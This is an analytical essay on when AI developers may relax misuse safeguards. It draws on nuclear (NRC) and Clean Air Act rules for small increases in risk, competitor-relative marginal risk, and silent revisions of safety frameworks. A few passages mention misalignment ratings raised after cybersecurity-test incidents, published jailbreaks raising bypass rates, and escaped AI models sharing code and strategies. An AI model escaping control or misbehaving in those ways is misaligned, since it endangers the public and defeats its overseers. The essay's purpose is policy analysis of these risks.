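Planning around the highest estimate makes sense when the harm is irreversible and the range is believable. In this example it rules out any relaxation, even though two of the three cases allow at least three relaxations. The rule becomes even stricter when several inputs are uncertain. Suppose a developer multiplies three independent estimates, each with only a 5% chance of being exceeded by the true value. All three true values would exceed their estimates only once in 8,000 times, so the product is far more pessimistic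 than any single estimate.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model itself acts harmfully against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but it was less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Senior people at the company argued on both sides.

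However, a high estimate of the baseline isn't always the cautious choice. Suppose a relaxation opens a new route for attackers that adds 5 in 10,000 to the risk, whatever the baseline is. That is a 50% increase over the high baseline but a 500% increase over the middle one. So if a developer judges relaxations by the percentage they add, inflating the baseline to be safe makes its test easier to pass.

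The mean is the natural choice for weighing expected harm against expected benefits because it weights each possible baseline by its probability. But improbable high baselines can dominate it, and these tend to have the least evidence. If the developer adds a fourth case of 1 in 100 and gives it a 10% probability, the mean at launch rises from 3.7 to 13.3 in 10,000, which is already over the limit.

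When the effect of a relaxation depends on the baseline, the developer has to calculate the risk in each case separately before averaging. Suppose a relaxation doubles the risk in the low and middle cases but quadruples it in the high case, because the skilled attackers who make the baseline high also gain the most from the change. Multiplying the mean baseline by the average ratio of 2.67 gives 9.9 in 10,000, just within the limit, but the correct mean is 14.1 in 10,000, above the limit.

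A limit on the absolute rise in risk works well if the developer can estimate the added risk separately from the baseline, as when a relaxation opens a new route for attackers. US nuclear regulators use a rule of this kind for very small increases. Such a limit is less helpful when a relaxation multiplies the existing risk, because the rise is then as uncertain as the baseline. In the example, the first doubling could add 0.1, 1 or 10 in 10,000. The limit can also allow a small addition to a risk that is already much too high.

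A limit on the ratio to a fixed baseline avoids most of the guesswork, because the developer can usually check the ratio by testing pass-through rates. It is the most practical of these rules for routine decisions, but it can't establish that the risk is acceptable. In the high case, a limit of four times the launch risk lets the total reach 40 in 10,000, which is four times the total-risk limit. The same rule prevents a harmless third doubling in the low case.

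An accidental gap in the safeguards at launch also makes the ratio misleading. In the earlier example, the classifier misses 1% of the attempts it screens, but about 3% of all attempts get through because some bypass it. If the developer uses 3% as its launch baseline and then closes the gap, it can later let the rate triple from 1% back to 3% without reporting any increase over launch. To avoid this, the developer should use the safeguards it intended to have at launch as the baseline and record the gap as a separate increase.

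Waiting is useful if better evidence is coming. An audit of which traffic the classifiers check could show fairly soon whether the safeguards are running, and another round of red-teaming could improve the estimate of a relaxation's effect. Estimating the baseline from years without an incident would take centuries. During a delay, the current risk remains and the safeguards keep blocking legitimate users. If the developer has serious reason to think the high case is true, it is already at its limit and may need to tighten its safeguards while it investigates.

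## How regulators of nuclear plants and air pollution count small increases

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998 and issued its third revision in January 2018. The guide explains how a nuclear plant's operator can use risk calculations to support a request to change the plant's operating requirements. For example, an operator might want to test a valve less often, or keep the plant running for longer while a backup generator is under repair. The NRC limits the risk that each change may add, and for all but the smallest changes it also considers the plant's total risk.

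### The NRC's limits

The main measure is core damage frequency, how often a reactor is expected to have an accident that damages its core. A second measure, large early release frequency, covers accidents in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect the people nearby. Both are easiest to read per million reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

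| Region | Added core damage accidents | Added large early releases | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Under 1 | Under 0.1 | No need to calculate the total |
| II | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Total must be below 100 for core damage and 10 for releases |
| I | Over 10 | Over 1 | The NRC doesn't normally consider the change |

A change has to satisfy the limits for both measures, and one that clearly reduces risk passes automatically. The NRC derived the limits from its safety goals, which define an acceptable risk from nuclear plants as 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. It treats the limits as approximate and examines a request more closely as the result nears one. A plant that approves its own changes has less leeway and has to take any change that exceeds a limit to the NRC.

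The lighter requirement for very small increases saves plants from calculating a total that would hardly affect the decision. But if a partial analysis, a newly found weakness or the plant's own history suggests that the total is well above 100, the plant may have to explain why it shouldn't be reducing risk instead.

The NRC acknowledges that it could, in theory, have allowed any increase in risk that still left the public adequately protected. It chose to permit only small increases because the calculations are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

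### Two sample changes

Suppose a plant wants to test a backup pump less often, and the change would add 0.4 core damage accidents and 0.03 large early releases per million reactor-years. Both increases fall in Region III, so the plant doesn't have to calculate its total risk.

It also wants to run for longer with an emergency generator out of service, which would add 4 core damage accidents and 0.3 large early releases. Those increases put the request in Region II. The NRC can consider it if the plant's totals are 30 and 3, but the plant doesn't qualify if its core damage total is 120, even though the change adds the same risk.

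The second measure matters when a change affects the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material inside. A change that adds 0.4 core damage accidents and 0.3 large early releases is in Region III by the first measure but Region II by the second, so the operator needs to know the plant's total for large early releases.

### Tracking and bundling

The first edition already told plants to track the cumulative effect of their changes, and by 2011 the NRC had specified that they should count reductions in risk too. A plant whose result approaches or slightly exceeds a limit should also report the combined effect of its previous changes, the trend in both measures, and whether it could make the change with a smaller increase in risk.

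The guide has no separate limit on the sum of past increases, so only the limit on total risk stops a long series of them. Suppose a plant starts at 20 core damage accidents per million reactor-years and makes changes that add 9 each. After eight changes it is at 92, more than four times its starting level, and a ninth would take it over 100. The limit on each step is an absolute number, so it doesn't grow as the plant's risk rises, as a limit of 10% of current risk would.

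The plant could make 88 changes that each add 0.9 and still be just below 100, and the guide wouldn't require it to calculate the total for any of them. Tracking would probably reveal the trend long before that. But the guide is voluntary, and a plant may use another method if it can justify that method to the NRC.

Plants can also combine several changes in one request, so that a reduction in risk offsets an increase. If one change adds 8 core damage accidents and another removes 7.5, together they add only 0.5 and fall in Region III. If any change raises risk, the NRC asks for the effect and uncertainty of every change in the request. The changes should normally be related, for example by affecting the same system. Together, they also shouldn't create important new accident sequences or turn a minor kind of accident into a major one.

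### Uncertainty and layers of protection

The NRC compares mean values with its limits after the plant's operator has carried the uncertainty about failure rates through the calculation. Averaging the failure rates first can give the wrong answer when the same uncertain number appears twice. Suppose two identical valves share a failure probability that is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The mean is 10%, and multiplying it by itself gives a 1% chance that both valves fail. But the true probability is the same for both valves, so the chance that both fail is either 0.01% or 3.61%, and the correct mean is about 1.8%. An AI developer could make the same mistake by multiplying the average pass-through rates of two classifiers when the same flaw in its test makes both rates uncertain.

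Other uncertainties are harder to put into numbers. When experts disagree about how to model something, the plant's operator tries reasonable alternatives and checks that the change generally stays in its region. Some risks are missing from the model. The NRC gives the example of a plant's organizational performance, whose effect nobody can calculate explicitly. The operator can respond to such gaps by extending the analysis, accepting stricter limits, or designing the change so that it doesn't affect the risks the model leaves out.

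A change that meets every numerical limit can still fail, because the plant must also preserve defense in depth, meaning several successive layers of protection. The NRC counts four layers: a design that keeps accidents from starting, systems that prevent core damage, the containment, and measures such as evacuation. Plants have these layers partly because they may stop an accident nobody foresaw. A change shouldn't significantly weaken any layer, and the plant shouldn't rely too much on procedures to make up for weaker equipment. An AI developer would make a similar substitution if it replaced a blocking classifier with staff who review suspicious conversations later.

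Plants assess defense in depth under seven headings, including redundancy and protection against human error. When the NRC drafted the 2018 edition of its guide, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked whether small effects under several headings could add up to a significant one. The NRC agreed in its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285* that they could, and revised the guide so that plants also consider the combined effect.

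The plant must separately maintain its safety margins. It must still meet the relevant engineering codes or approved alternatives, and its safety analyses must leave enough room for errors in the data. If a broad change has uncertain effects, the NRC expects the plant to introduce it gradually and monitor the equipment, so it can correct any deterioration before safety suffers.

### When many components get worse at once

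Some changes affect a whole class of equipment. The federal rule 10 CFR 50.69 lets a plant sort its equipment by importance to safety and apply less demanding quality, purchasing and testing requirements to the less important items. Nobody knows exactly how much less reliable this makes a valve. One slightly worse valve may hardly matter, but the plant may relax the requirements for a great many components. The NRC's main concern with changes on this scale is that together they could cause an unacceptable number of failures.

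The plant therefore does a sensitivity study. It multiplies the failure rates of all the less important components by the same factor, recalculates both risk measures, and compares the increases with the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174. NEI 00-04, the industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, suggests a factor of 3 to 5, and plants commonly use 3. As a plant sorts more systems, it repeats the study with all the systems it has sorted so far.

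Raising all the rates together matters because components back each other up. If two pumps each fail independently 1% of the time, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. Tripling the failure rate of one pump raises that to 3 in 10,000, and tripling both raises it to 9 in 10,000.

The study is supposed to show that total risk would rise only slightly even if all these components became three times as likely to fail. The factor of three isn't a prediction of how much worse the equipment will get. The industry argues that such a broad decline is unlikely and that a plant would notice the extra failures and correct them before the decline went that far. That argument is reasonable for valves and pumps, which plants inspect and repair, but the study is less reassuring if a failure can spread before anyone notices.

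### The Davis-Besse reactor

In 2001 the NRC wanted certain plants to inspect the lids of their reactor vessels for cracks by the end of the year. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio asked for more time. The NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002 and used Regulatory Guide 1.174 to help justify the delay. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

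The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the decision in 2004. It concluded that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even this low estimate exceeded the levels the NRC generally accepts. The NRC had also used a guide meant for changes to a plant's license to decide whether a plant should shut down. Better modeling would have corrected only part of the problem, since the NRC's own estimate was already high enough to be a reason to refuse.

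### The NRC's proposals of 2026

A rule called 10 CFR 50.59 lets plants make some changes without asking the NRC. One condition is that the change must not cause a "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood of certain accidents and equipment failures. Regulatory Guide 1.174 doesn't cover these changes. In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting plants use risk calculations to show that an increase is minimal. The proposal is part of a broad revision of NRC rules that President Trump ordered in May 2025.

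*Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, gives limits for changes that a nuclear plant could make without prior approval. Each change would have to add fewer than 0.5 core damage accidents and 0.05 large early releases per million reactor-years, half of what Regulatory Guide 1.174 counts as very small. However small the change, the plant's totals would also have to stay below 100 core damage accidents and 10 large early releases per million reactor-years. A plant that starts at 20 core damage accidents could still make 199 changes that add 0.4 each without prior approval, if every change met the other conditions.

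The committee supports the proposal overall but warned that revising so many rules so quickly could produce contradictions, and that removing detailed requirements could accidentally create new weaknesses. It also noted that direct use of risk models raises questions about the models' quality and about updates made after the NRC has approved the original. An update could lower the calculated risk without any physical change to the plant, making room for more increases in risk. The NRC expects to issue the final rule in December (Marlin 2026, *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*).

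Some new reactors will have licenses that rely much more on risk calculations from the start. NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2025) explains that the existing criteria for making changes without approval may not suit these reactors. In June, NRC (2026) endorsed an alternative.

### The Clean Air Act's increments

The US Clean Air Act handles small increases in pollution without calculating risk. National standards limit the concentration of common pollutants, but in a region with very clean air, many new factories could each respect the standard and together raise pollution to the limit. In 1977 Congress therefore also limited how far pollution may rise in clean areas. The permitted rise is called an increment.

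For nitrogen dioxide, the national standard is an annual average of 100 micrograms per cubic meter of air. The allowed increase is 2.5 micrograms in large national parks and wilderness areas and 25 in most other places. Where the allowed increase is 25, a concentration that starts at 20 may rise to 45, but one that starts at 85 may rise only to 100 because the national standard still applies.

The baseline date for an area is the day someone first completes an application to build or expand a large source of the pollutant there. From then on, every change in emissions counts against the increment, including those from small businesses and traffic. Construction at large plants counts from an earlier nationwide date, which for nitrogen dioxide is 8 February 1988. Issuing more permits doesn't move the baseline, but closing or cleaning up an old source can free up part of the increment.

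Applicants calculate the rise by listing the changes in emissions since the baseline date and using a computer model of how pollution spreads to work out their effect at each location. Suppose new sources have added 21 micrograms at one spot and the closure of a plant has removed 4, for a net rise of 17. A factory that adds 6 would bring the rise to 23, which is within the increment of 25. Another factory that adds 3 would then bring it to 26, which exceeds the increment.

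Nobody needs to know the baseline concentration for this calculation, because the contributions of different sources simply add up, at least approximately. If source i emits E_i, and each unit of its emissions adds k_i to the concentration at some location, then

rise in concentration = Σ k_i × ΔE_i

where ΔE_i is the change in the source's emissions since the baseline date. Sources that haven't changed drop out. The method doesn't remove the need for old data entirely, since someone has to know what the changed sources emitted at the baseline date. Checking the national standard also requires an estimate of the actual concentration today.

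### Where the increments fall short

Old emissions can be hard to reconstruct, so people can dispute a baseline even when it is fixed in law. In the early 2000s, North Dakota and the federal Environmental Protection Agency disagreed about whether sulfur dioxide had exceeded the increment at Theodore Roosevelt National Park. Part of the dispute was about how much to assume old power plants had emitted at the baseline date.

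The baseline can also be set too late. In an area where nobody has applied to build a large source, small sources can multiply without using any of the increment. When someone does apply, the pollution from those small sources becomes part of the baseline.

A third weakness resembles the step-by-step test for relaxations. Permit officials often excuse an applicant from the full calculation if the new source would contribute less than a "significant impact level", commonly 1 microgram for nitrogen dioxide. Thirty sources that each add 0.9 micrograms at the same spot would raise the concentration by 27 micrograms, more than the increment, and no applicant would have had to calculate the total. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down such an exemption for fine particles. The agency had conceded that its rule wrongly left officials no discretion to require the full calculation when a small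 addition could still matter. It has since recommended such thresholds again, but officials now have to justify using them in each case.

### What carries over to AI

The NRC's lighter requirement for very small increases could work for some relaxations. Suppose a developer exempts 50 vetted researchers from a classifier and believes that at most 1 in 10,000 such people would misuse the model. The exemption adds at most 0.005 expected attackers, and the developer can calculate this without knowing how many attackers it already has. The estimate depends on the vetting, and the developer would have to add the risk that someone steals an account. It would also have to count the exemptions, because 200 exemptions like this one would add up to one expected attacker.

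An AI developer can easily keep a record of every safeguard change since a fixed date, like the list of emission changes. It is harder to copy the practice of adding the changes up, because the effects of relaxing safeguards often multiply. The closest AI equivalent of an increment is therefore a limit on the ratio of current risk to risk at launch. A developer can usually check that limit without knowing what the risk at launch was.

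A developer that has judged several safeguards unimportant one at a time could also run the same kind of sensitivity study as under 10 CFR 50.69 before loosening any of them. In the earlier example with refusals, a classifier and monitoring, 5 of 1,000 attempts succeed at launch. If only one of the three safeguards lets through three times as many attempts, 15 succeed. If all three do, 135 succeed. A factor of 3 may be far too small, however, since a good jailbreak could raise a classifier's pass-through rate from 10% to nearly 100%.

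The NRC is stricter about changes that plants approve themselves, which seems especially relevant because AI developers generally approve their own relaxations of safeguards. A developer could treat its limits as firm for routine decisions and send any change that exceeds them to people outside the team that wants it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear risk models draw on decades of operating experience, a published technical standard and independent review, and AI has nothing comparable. Anthropic's August estimate for novel biological and chemical weapons works out to roughly 5 to 2,000 catastrophes per million years. The NRC's total limit for core damage is 100 per million reactor-years. That limit doesn't transfer to AI because the harms are very different, but a range as wide as Anthropic's would make almost any fixed limit hard to apply. With a limit of 100 per million years,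 for example, the low estimate would leave plenty of room for relaxations, while the high estimate would already be 20 times the limit.

Nuclear models commonly assume that a component has a constant chance of failing when the plant needs it. Wear may raise that chance, but AI safeguards also face attackers who adapt and search for moments when a safeguard and its backup will both fail. Once someone publishes a working prompt, the pass-through rate can jump for everyone at once. The NRC wants monitoring to catch deterioration long before it threatens public health, but an AI developer may have only hours to catch such a jump.

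AI products also change too quickly for this kind of review. A reactor runs for decades, so its operator can spend months analyzing a change and then use the result for years. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 within three months, so a six-month analysis of it would have been out of date before it was finished.

Even a reliable limit for one deployment would not cap the total risk from all deployments. The NRC's limits apply to each reactor separately. The US has a little under 100 reactors, and if all of them were at the core damage limit, there would be about one core damage accident a century. The Clean Air Act's increments cap the total rise in pollution at each location, whichever companies cause it, because people there breathe the combined pollution. A limit that an AI developer sets for itself is like the NRC's in that it covers only that developer's models, but attackers can use any developer's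 model.

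## Risk relative to competitors, and what developers' policies say about lowering safeguards

A developer can also defend relaxing a safeguard by pointing to its competitors. Suppose another company already offers a model with the same dangerous ability and no comparable safeguard. Anyone the careful developer turns away can use that model instead, so removing the careful developer's safeguard adds little harm. Several large AI companies have written a version of this argument into their safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they will handle catastrophic risks from their models.

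The argument relies on marginal risk, the difference a deployment makes compared with a chosen alternative. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists several alternatives, including the state of the world in some earlier year, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. Unlike an earlier year, which is fixed, a competitor baseline changes whenever a competitor releases something new.

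Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, partly because it is easier to estimate than absolute risk. But they object to using competitors as the baseline, which other industries rarely do. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Still, it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers. The nearest parallel they mention is biosecurity, where a laboratory may add relatively little risk by working with a virus that other laboratories already handle, though those laboratories are strictly regulated.

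### When a competitor makes a safeguard redundant

The argument holds only if the competitor's model is a real substitute and the blocked attackers switch to it. The harm must also depend on whether the ability is available at all, not on how many people use poorly protected models.

A developer's safeguards can matter even if nearly all the attackers they block switch to a competitor's model. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts with a careful developer's model, and its safeguards let 10 succeed. A competitor offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, and every unblocked attempt succeeds. The effect of removing the careful developer's safeguards then depends on how many of the 990 blocked attempts would have been repeated on the competitor's model.

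| Share of blocked attackers who switch | Successes with the safeguards | Successes without them | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 99% | 990 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 80% | 802 | 1,000 | 198 |
| 50% | 505 | 1,000 | 495 |

If 80% switch, removing the safeguards raises the number of successful attacks across both models by about 25%. On the careful developer's own model, the number rises a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000. Both figures are correct, but a developer that wants to loosen its safeguards will find the decision easier to defend with the 25% figure.

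A competitor baseline also makes each step in a series look very small. If the developer loosens its safeguards so that 30 attempts succeed instead of 10, the total across both models rises from 802 to 806, or half a percent, because most of the extra attackers would have succeeded elsewhere. About fifty steps of that size would remove the safeguards completely and add all 198 attacks.

### Judging someone else's model

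Developers find it hard to measure what even their own models can do. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a competitor's model, a developer may have access only to published test results, which can be incomplete, use different methods or overstate the model's performance. A developer that trusts these results may treat the competitor's model as a substitute for its own when attackers would find it much less useful.

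The developer then has to establish that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and outsiders can't discover all of them by using the model. For example, if a company answers a suspicious request but bans the user the next day, anyone who tries only one prompt will underestimate its safeguards. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards.

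A developer that is 80% sure a competitor's model is equally capable, and 80% sure that model's safeguards are weaker, should be only about 64% sure of both if the two judgments are independent. Competitive pressure may also lead the developer to overrate its own safeguards and underrate everyone else's. Joint testing could help, and some companies have evaluated each other's models. The comparison is probably most reliable for open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them.

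### Whether attackers would switch

To use the less protected model, an attacker has to know that it exists and what it can do. Information about dangerous abilities often isn't public, and someone planning an attack may use the best-known model. If that model's developer lowers its safeguards, the change helps people who would never have found the alternative.

Switching also takes some effort. Williams and colleagues think it probably takes little in most cases, but moving from a commercial service to an open model can mean finding suitable hardware and getting the software to work. That extra work would matter most for the novices whom many safeguards target.

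They think a second poorly protected model would probably give attackers some extra help. Suppose a novice has no chance of success without AI, a 2% chance with either of two models, and a 5% chance with both, because one is better for planning and the other for laboratory work. The first company to drop its safeguards raises the novice's chance by 2 percentage points. The second raises it by 3, even though its model is no more dangerous than the first and attackers could already get a comparable one.

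### Harm that grows with the number of users

Accidents don't fit the argument well. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice or encourages a suicidal user harms the people who use it, whatever other chatbots exist. Suppose a poorly protected model has 10 million users and seriously harms 10 of them each year, or one in a million. If a company with 50 million users lowers its safeguards to the same standard, its model could seriously harm up to 50 more people a year. OpenAI's plan for an adult mode raised this kind of risk. Minors whom ChatGPT's age check mistook for adults would still have been at risk even if a competitor already offered explicit chat.

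The argument is weaker still when the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control. If one such model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a second with an independent 1% chance nearly doubles the risk. Williams and colleagues also suggest that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which would make them harder to control than a single model.

The competitor argument is therefore strongest for deliberate misuse by well-informed attackers who need only one capable model and can easily switch. That may describe some professional criminals, but it describes novices poorly and doesn't cover accidents.

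### How the comparison can erode safeguards

Even if developers assessed each other's models perfectly, they could still weaken safeguards across the industry. This might happen suddenly if one company drops its safeguards and the others follow to avoid losing customers. The least responsible developer would then set the standard for everyone, unless a government intervened.

The erosion can also be gradual, which Williams and colleagues compare to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. Each company relaxes its safeguards in a way that adds little to the total risk, and nobody tracks the combined increase. Suppose each developer is allowed to raise the industry's total risk by 1% a month. A single developer would raise it by about 13% in a year. Ten developers would more than triple it, though none of them would have approved a step larger than 1%. This is the rolling baseline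 problem again, except that other companies took the earlier steps, and the developer may not know about them.

Sudden and gradual erosion need different remedies. Someone would probably notice a sudden collapse, and a regulator with the power to intervene could stop it. Stopping gradual erosion requires someone to estimate the industry's total risk, and no individual developer has the information to do that or much incentive to try.

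### What one developer's restraint achieves

There is a reasonable case for relaxing safeguards when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Strict safeguards then add very little safety, but they still cost the developer money and block its users' legitimate work, such as that of the cyber defenders who kept running into refusals. Losing customers to a less safe model might also make accidents more common. If 10 million people switched from a model that seriously harms one in a million of its users each year to one that seriously harms four in a million, 30 more people would be seriously harmed each year.

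On the other hand, a company known for safety may find it easier to attract customers and staff, and it has less to change when regulation arrives. Lowering safeguards can also increase its legal liability, because it would struggle to argue that a risk was unforeseeable if it once had safeguards against it.

A more basic objection is that other people's recklessness doesn't normally excuse one's own. A chemical plant with a 1% yearly chance of poisoning a town doesn't become acceptable because a second plant nearby is just as dangerous. There are also only a few leading AI developers. If five contribute equally to a 10% risk of global catastrophe, each contributes about 2%, which is still an enormous risk to impose on everyone else.

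That calculation adds the contributions together, which is inaccurate when the risks are very large. Suppose each developer independently has a 50% chance of causing the same irreversible catastrophe. With three developers, the chance that it happens is 87.5%. A fourth raises it to about 94%, so its marginal risk is only about 6 percentage points, even though it is as dangerous as the first. If the developers use similar technology and would all fail for the same reason, the fourth might add no risk.

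The arithmetic is right, but it is a poor defense of the fourth developer, whose marginal risk is small only because the risk from the other three is already so high. If all four stopped together, they would remove the whole 94% risk, but any one of them stopping alone would remove only 6 points. Closing one of two routes to a model likewise removes little risk when attackers can use the other. The calculation also leaves out that a new developer may intensify competition and push the others to take more risks.

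Courts have dealt with a version of this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who works in five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at that mine. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every operator liable for failing to protect the worker.

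Some people who build advanced AI would reply that they don't rely on marginal risk, because they believe their participation improves the odds of a good outcome. That may justify founding a company, but it doesn't show that any particular relaxation is safe. The size of each relaxation's marginal effect still matters, and the developer has to estimate how many attackers would switch rather than assume that they all would.

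### The clauses on competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. Microsoft, for example, considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models.

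OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, has the most detailed clause. It covers the case in which another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it can rigorously confirm the facts and judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information that supports this claim.

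The promise to stay more protective stops two companies that both follow it from repeatedly undercutting each other. It does less when a competitor abandons its safeguards altogether, since a developer that lets 90% of attacks through is still more protective than one that lets all of them through. How far OpenAI could lower its safeguards in that case depends on what it counts as a "meaningful" increase in overall risk. The clause sets no numerical limit and doesn't require OpenAI to consider the combined effect of successive adjustments, or to restore its safeguards if the competitor later improves its own.

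The clause concerns only the level of safeguards OpenAI requires, so OpenAI probably doesn't have to publicly acknowledge a relaxation that it believes still meets that level. Most of the relaxations in 2026 seem to be of this kind, because developers justified them with better classifiers and vetted users.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that the framework first set out. OpenAI still used the framework on 1 September to rate Astra's cyber capabilities, and its *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The April 2025 clause therefore appears to be current. In a May 2026 document on how its practices fit Californian and EU law, OpenAI (2026) describes the framework as the foundation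 of its approach.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an emergency, for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, a broader clause allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. The company reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government for regulation. The clause was still in the May 2025 version.

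Under its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended level of security, such as protection against model theft, if a model's capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. DeepMind also argues that some protections are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

| Clause | Baseline | Must successive reductions be added together? | Must the developer disclose the reduction? |
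|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor's system without comparable safeguards | The clause has no such rule | Yes, publicly, with supporting information |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A competitor without equivalent safeguards | The clause has no such rule | It must acknowledge the overall risk; the clause doesn't mention announcing the reduction itself |
| DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | The passage on security levels has no such rule | That passage has no such rule |

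### Newer provisions

Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. *Silent Revision*, which compares successive versions of these frameworks, shows how the role of competitors changed. The version before 3.0 committed Anthropic to pausing the training of a sufficiently capable model until the required security was in place. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it commits to delaying development or deployment as far as necessary to contain catastrophic risk. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

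The May 2025 clause applied only if a competitor lacked equivalent safeguards. Under the newer rule, a competitor that is close behind can end Anthropic's duty to delay even if that competitor is just as careful. The earlier clause concerns required safeguards and the newer rule concerns delay, but both make Anthropic's obligations depend on other companies.

Anthropic's regular Risk Reports instead rate the current level of risk, so Anthropic doesn't need to add up its relaxations if it makes each assessment afresh. It has raised a rating after discovering a gap in its safeguards. But the ratings are broad labels such as "very low" and "low", so several relaxations could occur without changing the rating.

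Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework, published in April 2026, strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six. According to *Silent Revision*, the previous version had begun to let marginal risk relative to competitors inform decisions about deployment, not only security.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model met the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, both could fall below the threshold because neither is essential. The earlier example of two classifiers that miss the same attacks has the same structure, because removing either one alone changes nothing.

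Meta replaced this framework in April 2026. Under the old version, Meta would not release high-risk models. Under the new one, it deploys them with safeguards, but only once it has strong additional evidence that the safeguards withstand attacks and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. That condition is based on a level of risk, not on a comparison with competitors. If Meta kept applying it after launch, it would limit the combined effect of any number of relaxations.

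xAI's framework of June 2026 also refers to a level. xAI has to determine whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable with a margin of safety. The earlier version contained a number: the model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. That was a lenient limit, but an outsider could check it more easily than a general promise of acceptable risk.

Williams and colleagues think the EU's Code of Practice lets a company compare its security with that of open models, but they find it less clear whether the company may do the same for other safeguards. The Code's rule on similar models is stricter and normally allows comparison only with a reference model that has completed a full assessment.

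The Code also requires companies to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and to send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. California requires large developers to publish a materially modified framework within thirty days, with a justification. These duties apply to the written framework, so a company that loosens a classifier without editing its framework doesn't trigger them.

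### Undisclosed changes to written frameworks

A framework sets out what the developer has promised to check before it relaxes a safeguard. Deleting or weakening a promise does not itself relax a safeguard, but it can make later relaxations easier to approve.

*Silent Revision* measures how many changes to these promises a reader could learn about from the developer's own account of a revision. The study collected every public version that could be found of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered, for instance, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the developer.

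Some accounts mention a change without explaining it. Microsoft moved its discussion of possible improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, but its changelog mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence". The study calls such a change partially announced, and counts it as silent under its strict measure but not under its lenient one.

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the revision, and the other four were all from xAI, which published none. Of the 392 material changes in those eight pairs, 252 (64%) were silent under the strict measure and 118 (30%) under the lenient one. The strict figure falls to 49% when changes are counted by section instead of by commitment, so the result depends partly on how finely one divides the text.

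A long explanation can still leave out many changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words on version 3.0 and openly discussed why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but 58 of the 86 material changes were silent under the strict measure. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI disclosed the new clause on competitors in the changelog for its 2025 framework, but didn't mention a footnote under which models derived from one below the High threshold, for example by fine-tuning, ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

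Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Developers also added 173 new commitments. DeepMind weakened one threshold by removing its baseline. The earlier version concerned AI progress accelerating substantially, for example twofold, from the rates of 2020 to 2024, while the new version refers only to "historical rates". In its announcement, DeepMind described its thresholds as "sharpened".

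Under the strict measure, developers made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mention the general subject of a change about as often whether they weaken or strengthen a commitment, but they are less likely to make the direction clear when they weaken it.

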